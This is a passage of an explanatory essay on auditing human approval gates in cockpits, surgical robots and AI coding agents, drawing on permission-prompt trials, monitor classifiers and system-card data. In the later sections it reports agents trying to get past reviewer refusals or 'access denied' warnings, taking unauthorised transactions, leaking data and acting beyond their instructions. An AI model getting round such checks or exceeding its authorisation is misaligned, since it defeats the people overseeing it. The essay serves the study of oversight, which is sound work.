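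In a closer look at 31 of the flights, 89% of 518 deviations had no visible outcome beyond weakening a safeguard, while 44 put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as the wrong speed. Dismukes and Berman take this as a sign that the overlapping safeguards work fairly well. But pilots who skip a check therefore rarely see a bad result, which makes skipping checks an easy habit to acquire.

Many of the deviations behind the 18% were too small to be worth correcting, so it is not a catch rate in the sense used for a gate. Crews caught 36% of errors in a line audit that Dismukes and Berman cite, and 63% in a simulator study. These rates are probably higher in part because the observers ignored trivial deviations. The 40% for the flight management system is closer to what an auditor of route changes needs, but it is based on 40 cases, so the true rate could be from about 25% to 57%. The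 40% may also be too high, because Berman could not count errors that both he and the crew missed.

Each flight had only one observer, so nobody could check his judgements. He used the direction of the pilots' heads to infer where they were looking. He also found more checklist and operating deviations on the aircraft he knew best. The crews knew he was there, which probably made them more careful than usual.

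### Robot logs, room recorders and device reports

A surgical robot's log should be the easiest place to find out what the surgeon approved, if the manufacturer designed it for that. A waterjet robot's log would need to record the landmarks the software proposed, the landmarks the surgeon approved, the time between the two, and who pressed the button. A bone-milling robot's log would also need the fit error and the result of any check on a separate landmark.

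Even a complete log doesn't show whether the surgeon looked at the ultrasound image before approving the landmarks, but a camera in the room can help. *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program* describes a recorder that combines sound, video and data about the patient and the room for analysis by trained reviewers and software. An auditor could match the video to the robot's log and see whether the surgeon was reading the screen or talking to a colleague when approving the landmarks.

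Device reports are a last resort for auditing a gate. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals must report device-related deaths and serious injuries. An auditor can use these reports, which are collected in the MAUDE database, to identify kinds of error to look for, but cannot calculate a catch rate from them.

### Checklists in the record and on video

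The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist provides good evidence of how far a record of approval can differ from what people did. Teams go through it before anaesthesia ("sign-in"), before the first cut ("time-out") and before the patient leaves the room ("sign-out"). It resembles a gate because the team should not continue before finishing each check, although no machine enforces this.

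*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the electronic records of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with video from an operating-room recorder. The circulating nurse was responsible for ticking off all 28 items on a computer. The researchers counted an item as done on the video only if somebody said it aloud at the right time.

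| Part of the checklist | Items done according to the record | Items done on video |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 80% | 40% |
| Time-out | 95% | 47% |
| Sign-out | 92% | 57% |
| Whole checklist | 89% | 47% |

The record also showed a sign-out in 93% of operations, but the video showed a sign-out in only 80%. The median time-out lasted about 42 seconds. The shortest lasted about 12 seconds, which would leave 1.5 seconds for each of the eight items.

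The video figures may be too low, because someone could have checked an item silently. But a silent check doesn't share information with the team, which is part of the checklist's purpose. The study covered one operating room, so the gap may be smaller or larger at other hospitals.

Hospitals in Colorado reported that using the surgical safety checklist was standard practice, but *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) found poor compliance across 854 observations at ten hospitals. *Changes in safety climate and teamwork in the operating room* describes teams that mostly did the sign-in after the time-out. In most cases, a nurse assistant handed the form to the nurse anaesthetists, who completed it without the rest of the team. An auditor who counted completed forms would have missed this.

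*Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* reports that observers at a Swiss hospital saw teams complete 96–100% of the relevant time-out items. However, staff openly acknowledged the observers in 21% of the observations, so the teams may have been more careful because they were being watched.

Unreliable records also make it hard to judge whether a safeguard works. Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Success for the Safe Surgery Checklist* (2017) summarises a study of more than 100 hospitals in Ontario, almost all of which reported over 90% compliance with a surgical safety checklist. After the hospitals introduced it, complications fell only from 3.86% to 3.82% and deaths from 0.71% to 0.65%, and neither change was statistically significant. The checklist may have done little good, or the teams may not have used it as fully as they reported, and the compliance rates don't show which.

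A stricter definition of a completed check would help. In *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance*, observers recorded whether the coordinator read each item aloud, whether somebody compared it with another source, such as the patient's wristband, and whether a second person confirmed it. Auditors could record the same three things when a surgeon approves a robot's plan.

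Automatic records are only a partial solution. *Increasing Completion Rate and Benefits of Checklists* tested smart glasses that displayed each item and logged the time when the surgeon confirmed it. Surgeons confirmed the correct operative site in all 15 operations with the glasses, in 6 of 12 with a wall poster, and in 1 of 20 when they worked from memory. An auditor could use the time stamps to spot a surgeon who confirmed ten items in five seconds. But a surgeon could also confirm an item at a plausible speed without checking it, so the auditor would need to compare some confirmations with the sound recording, which the glasses also store.

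### Who should audit

The people who run the gate should not be its only auditors. A manufacturer has a commercial reason to find that its proposals are good, and a hospital or airline has a reason to find that its staff are careful. But both also know things an outsider doesn't. The FAA handles this in line audits by having management and the pilots' association sponsor them together. Most observers are active pilots from the airline, and 10–20% come from outside because outsiders may notice problems that insiders have grown used to.

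For a surgical robot, a sensible equivalent would be for the hospital to choose the sample of operations, surgeons from another hospital to review it, and the manufacturer to supply the logs. The manufacturer should not choose the sample.

Auditors also need approvers to cooperate, and approvers may hide their mistakes if they expect punishment. Under the FAA's guidelines, observers do not record names, flight numbers or dates, crews may decline to take part, and the airline may not use the observations for discipline. The FAA warns that pilots who suspect spying will put on an "angel" performance, and it treats many refusals as a sign of distrust.

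An auditor who can't link observations to a person can't tell whether 100 missed errors came from many approvers or from two who never read the screen. A trusted third party could replace names with codes, so the auditor could see such a pattern without managers learning any names. But in a small hospital with three surgeons who use the robot, colleagues could probably guess whose code was whose.

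NASA's reporting system offers a stronger incentive. The FAA generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. The protection excludes accidents and crimes. A similar rule for approval gates could protect somebody who mistakenly approved a wrong plan, but not somebody who deliberately disabled the gate and hid the fact.

Operating-room staff are wary of recorders. Slosse, Allemang-Trivalle and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, surveyed 699 professionals and 132 patients in France. More than 80% of the professionals feared surveillance and control by their superiors, and more than 75% feared the data would be used against them. Most saw benefits for training, but more than half said they would feel mistrustful working in a room with a recorder. Only 36% of the anaesthesia professionals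 and 22% of the surgical professionals who opened the questionnaire completed it, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

Patients were more favourable, with 85% supporting the recorders and 77% expecting them to make staff more accountable. Among patients who had suffered complications, 70% endorsed using the recordings as legal evidence, compared with 47% of the others. A hospital can't fully satisfy both professionals and patients with one recording. It could keep the approved plan and the robot's log in the patient's medical record, where an injured patient can obtain them, and use the video only for audits, with strict limits on access and a short retention period. Slosse and colleagues found that nearly all the professionals wanted clear rules on who owns the data and how others may use it. A hospital should settle those rules before it starts recording.

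## Applying the lessons to other automated systems

A lesson from aircraft automation or surgical robots applies to another system only if the problem behind it exists there too. Surgeons recheck a bone-milling robot's registration because the patient's leg may have moved since the last check. Files can also change between when a program proposes deleting them and when someone approves, so a second check makes sense there too. The design of a surgical pedal has to allow for someone pressing harder when startled, but this doesn't apply to deleting files because no pedal is involved.

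The main new setting for approval gates is the AI agent, a program in which a language model uses tools to run commands, spend money, send messages or delete data. Many agents propose some of these actions to the user, who must approve them before they run. Time pressure is the best argument against a gate in a fighter about to hit the ground, but it is usually a weak one for agents, because an action such as deleting a database can be delayed by an hour. Habituation is a bigger worry, and developers have started to measure it.

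### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, it asks the user before it runs most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Both figures come from the company's usage data and don't show how carefully users read the prompts.

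Anthropic ran what amounts to a seeded-error test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like habituation, although people who get through 50 prompts may also differ from those who work more slowly.

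The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Even if real users caught twice as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly three-quarters of them.

Anthropic used the trial to justify replacing most of its approval prompts with "auto mode", in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. If the second model blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Anthropic tested the second model on the same dangerous commands it gave the testers.

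| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone caught 89%. Adding the tester as a second approver would have raised this to only 89.6%, because the testers caught almost nothing the check missed.

Anthropic sells the product, so it had a commercial reason to want this result. It published no false refusal rates for the trial. In an earlier test, Anthropic reported that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The company wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes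 changes to production systems.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents in ordinary language before starting work. Many of those users probably just wanted something different, so the figure doesn't measure how often people catch errors. But it suggests that people read a plan more closely than the fiftieth command they're asked to approve.

### How habits change with experience

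Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts to when it stops.

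Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each of the agent's actions to watching it and stepping in. In aviation terms, they move from management by consent to management by exception. The Decoder, a news site about AI, read the same data less favourably and wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, since interruptions nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without one.

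The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Others wanted to do the next step by hand. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the data do not show how many. The comparison also doesn't follow the same users over time, so part of the change may come from cautious users giving up the product early.

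Many users weaken the gate through their settings. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of the active users of its command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. If dangerous commands are equally common in those sessions, and users catch 13.6% of them in the other sessions, they catch at most about 10% of all dangerous commands.

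### How often the agent asks

Developers can enforce a gate in ordinary software, which holds certain commands until a person approves them, whatever the AI model does. They can also train the model to recognise consequential actions and ask for approval before taking them. Coverage then depends on the model's judgement, and developers report that coverage in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

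OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls the measure "confirmation recall", the percentage of relevant actions before which the agent correctly asked the user. In OpenAI's tests, an agent that operated a web browser scored 91.0%. OpenAI considered this an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were mistakes in the test. For critical actions, the agent scored 100% on purchases and on changes to who can open a document, and 99.9% on high-stakes messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores, apparently on the same measure, of 100% for financial transactions, 98% for high-stakes messages and 94% for confirmations in general.

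An agent could score 100% on recall by asking before every click, so recall needs to be reported with a figure for unnecessary prompts, which these cards do not give. Recall also doesn't measure how the user responds to the prompts. If an agent asks before 94% of the actions that need approval, and the user catches 14% of the wrong actions they are asked about, the gate stops about 13% of the wrong actions that need approval. Asking every time would raise that to 14%, while doubling the user's catch rate would raise it to 26%.

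OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures outcomes. OpenAI gave its agents office tasks designed to make mistakes likely, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It tested the agents with and without a written policy on when to get the user's approval.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
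|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy made a large difference to Sol, the older model, and a small one to Astra. The test for a worthwhile gate predicts this, since a better machine makes fewer errors for a gate to catch. The policy reduced unauthorised transactions much more than leaks. Perhaps models easily recognise a purchase as consequential but treat pasting a customer's details into a form as ordinary work. If so, telling the model to ask for approval more often won't help much, because it doesn't identify these cases as needing approval. A separate program that checks outgoing data would be better, much as separate circuits on the Therac-20 protected patients from a software error.

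On sensitive websites such as email and banking, the 2025 agent also had a "watch mode", which paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Like the da Vinci's head sensor, this mode can detect whether the user is present but not whether they are paying attention.

### Lessons that carry over

Designers of agents have good reason to require approval for only a few commands. Anthropic used its own model to classify 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built with its technology, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would need approval four times a day if only irreversible actions were gated. The classification is rough because the model assessed each action separately, and several harmless steps can add up to a harmful one. But even if the true share is five times higher, a reviewer would have 20 prompts a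 day to read instead of 500.

Irreversible actions are unusually easy to make reversible in software. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can review the changes. A designer can also have the agent move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or save a message as a draft instead of sending it.

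Where a gate remains, the prompt should show the consequences of approval. The same command to upload code may be routine or a serious leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public. Anthropic now gives its automatic check that information, and also gives it a list of unsaved work before any command that could discard it. A human approver needs the same facts, because "Publish 12 files to a public website" is much harder to approve by accident than a line of code ending in an address.

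The case for independent evidence also applies to software agents, because an agent can misunderstand a request and then describe its mistake convincingly. In one incident on which Anthropic based its design, a user told an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer system. The agent found the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to somebody else. The crew at Cali made a similar mistake when they entered a beacon by its letter. An approval prompt that repeated the agent's description, "cancel your job", would have looked right, but showing the job's owner, looked up separately, would have given the user a reason to refuse if the job was somebody else's.

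Anthropic applied this principle to its automatic check by hiding the agent's explanations from it, so that a persuasive explanation could not lead to a bad decision. The check receives only the user's messages and the proposed actions. It performed worse in tests when it also received the explanations and the results of earlier commands. Without them, however, it can't determine whether the agent looked up a job's number or invented it.

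In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had already agreed to it. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, does not authorise an agent to overwrite the code's history. Human approvers could make the same mistake, so it is safer to state the exact effect in the approval prompt than to ask whether to "continue with the clean-up".

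Measuring the catch rate is easier for agents than for aircraft or surgical robots. A manufacturer might struggle to recruit 15 surgeons for a test, while Anthropic's vendor found more than 1,000 testers. A company that uses agents could occasionally show its staff a harmless fake prompt and count how many refuse it. It should also count false refusals and tell staff that it runs these tests.

### Where the comparison weakens

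Agents differ from aircraft and surgical robots in ways that mostly make human approval less reliable.

| | Airliner | Surgical robot that follows a plan | AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval | Usually a few per flight | Usually a few per operation | Dozens or hundreds a day |
| Approver | A licensed pilot trained on the aircraft | A surgeon trained on the robot | Anyone with an account |
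| Proposal | A route on a map and in a list | A plan drawn on an image of the patient | Often a line of code |
| Another person to check | The second pilot | The operating room team | Often nobody |
| Changes to the machine | Need the regulator's approval if significant | Need clearance, or follow a plan agreed in advance | The developer decides |
| Investigation of accidents | A public authority | Mainly reports by manufacturers and hospitals | Mainly the developer |

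The number of prompts matters most, given how far the testers' catch rate fell within a single session. In a study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, which is long enough for a habit to form. A programmer who approves 100 commands a day will see more prompts in a month than the number of cutting plans many surgeons see in years.

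The same study examines whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. Directing the work and approving each command need different skills. A person can tell that a finished website looks right without knowing what a command to change its database will do. Even an expert may have little basis for a decision if the agent writes a long program, saves it and then asks permission to run it, because the prompt shows only the file's name and not any dangerous code inside.

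Agents also change quickly, so a measured catch rate goes out of date. In surgery, manufacturers can agree a plan for certain software changes with the FDA in advance. According to Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, the plan must describe the permitted changes, set criteria for accepting them and assess their effects. Agent developers could adopt a similar plan and repeat the seeded-error test whenever a new model proposes different kinds of commands. Currently, they generally decide for themselves which tests to repeat.

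Nearly all the figures above come from the companies that sell the agents. After the Cali crash, Colombia's aviation authority could publish an account that blamed the design more than the FAA did, and readers could compare the two. Agents have no established equivalent of these investigators. Nobody outside a company can count the dangerous commands its product failed to stop, even when the company describes ones it did stop.

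An agent may look for another way to act after a refusal, which a flight management system doesn't do when a pilot presses ERASE. OpenAI's card for Astra describes a test in which an automatic reviewer had just refused an agent's command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by proposing a similar command again, while Astra never did. In a second test, where the obstacle was a warning such as "access denied", Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual safeguards, and the stakes in the second were mostly low. Still, a gate for agents should block an effect, such as sending a file outside the company, and not just one way of achieving it.

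An approval gate checks only the commands routed through it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test, and OpenAI later said it believed the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

### What the rules ask

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

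These rules do not generally require a person to approve an action before the system takes it. A provider could comply even if its system acts by itself, provided that a person can realistically monitor and stop it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although the law allows exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

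Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or specify how to show that oversight is effective. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, judging by the trial with trained doctors in Pakistan. Article 14 covers only high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, so it usually doesn't apply to an ordinary coding agent.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

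The act leaves most of aviation to EASA, whose 2024 guidance on machine learning divides AI into assistance for a person, teamwork between person and machine, and advanced automation. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed rules on AI trustworthiness, covering the assistance and teamwork levels. According to *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026), EASA wants assistants that collaborate with pilots, explain what they are doing and remain under control.

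Their own experiment illustrates how a cockpit assistant might combine consent with exception. In a simulated Airbus A330 with an overheating engine, the assistant took over an incapacitated pilot's checklist. It displayed a countdown of 5 to 10 seconds before each action, during which the remaining pilot could stop it. The professional pilots who advised on the design thought switching off an engine was too significant to leave to the system alone and wanted it to involve the pilot in such decisions. Only four pilots took part, and the study collected their opinions but did not measure catch rates. Still, it is sensible to involve the pilot in the action with the most serious consequences.

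### Responsibility without control

Some critics think human oversight duties can do harm even when everyone follows them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame an accident on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the automated system. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the crew with a situation they did not understand.

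In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore give false reassurance and make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms while front-line staff take the blame. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

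Anthropic's trial of permission prompts supports the first half of Green's argument. About 95% of the testers approved a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones, yet when a user does the same, the log will record that person's consent. The trial does not show who gets the blame afterwards, which depends on contracts, employers and courts.

Defenders of oversight reply that these failures come from particular arrangements rather than from oversight in general. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight can work if the person has enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. The AI Act can also address part of the objection about blame, because it places duties on the provider and the organisation using the system. If the approver had no training or no authority to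 refuse, the organisation has broken the rules. Removing the person would not correct the machine's errors. For example, the crew of Qantas Flight 32 coped partly because they stopped following the computer's list.

Green and the defenders both want oversight that works, but they differ about what should happen when nobody has shown that it does. Green would hold back the algorithm, while a provider under Article 14 may be able to argue that its design makes effective oversight possible. Green's demand is better for high-stakes systems because a seeded-error test is a small burden compared with the harm that an untested gate could let through.

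Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its own figures support that, though the company also benefits from fewer interruptions. However, Elish's objection also applies to the alternative Anthropic prefers, in which people monitor agents and intervene when necessary. Somebody who is supposed to watch an agent for hours may have even less real control than somebody who answers its prompts, and is just as easy to blame.

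Whichever arrangement a designer chooses, the log should record what the approver could see, how long they had to decide and what would have happened if they had refused. An investigator could then judge whether the approver had a fair chance to stop the command, even if the only other evidence is their click.
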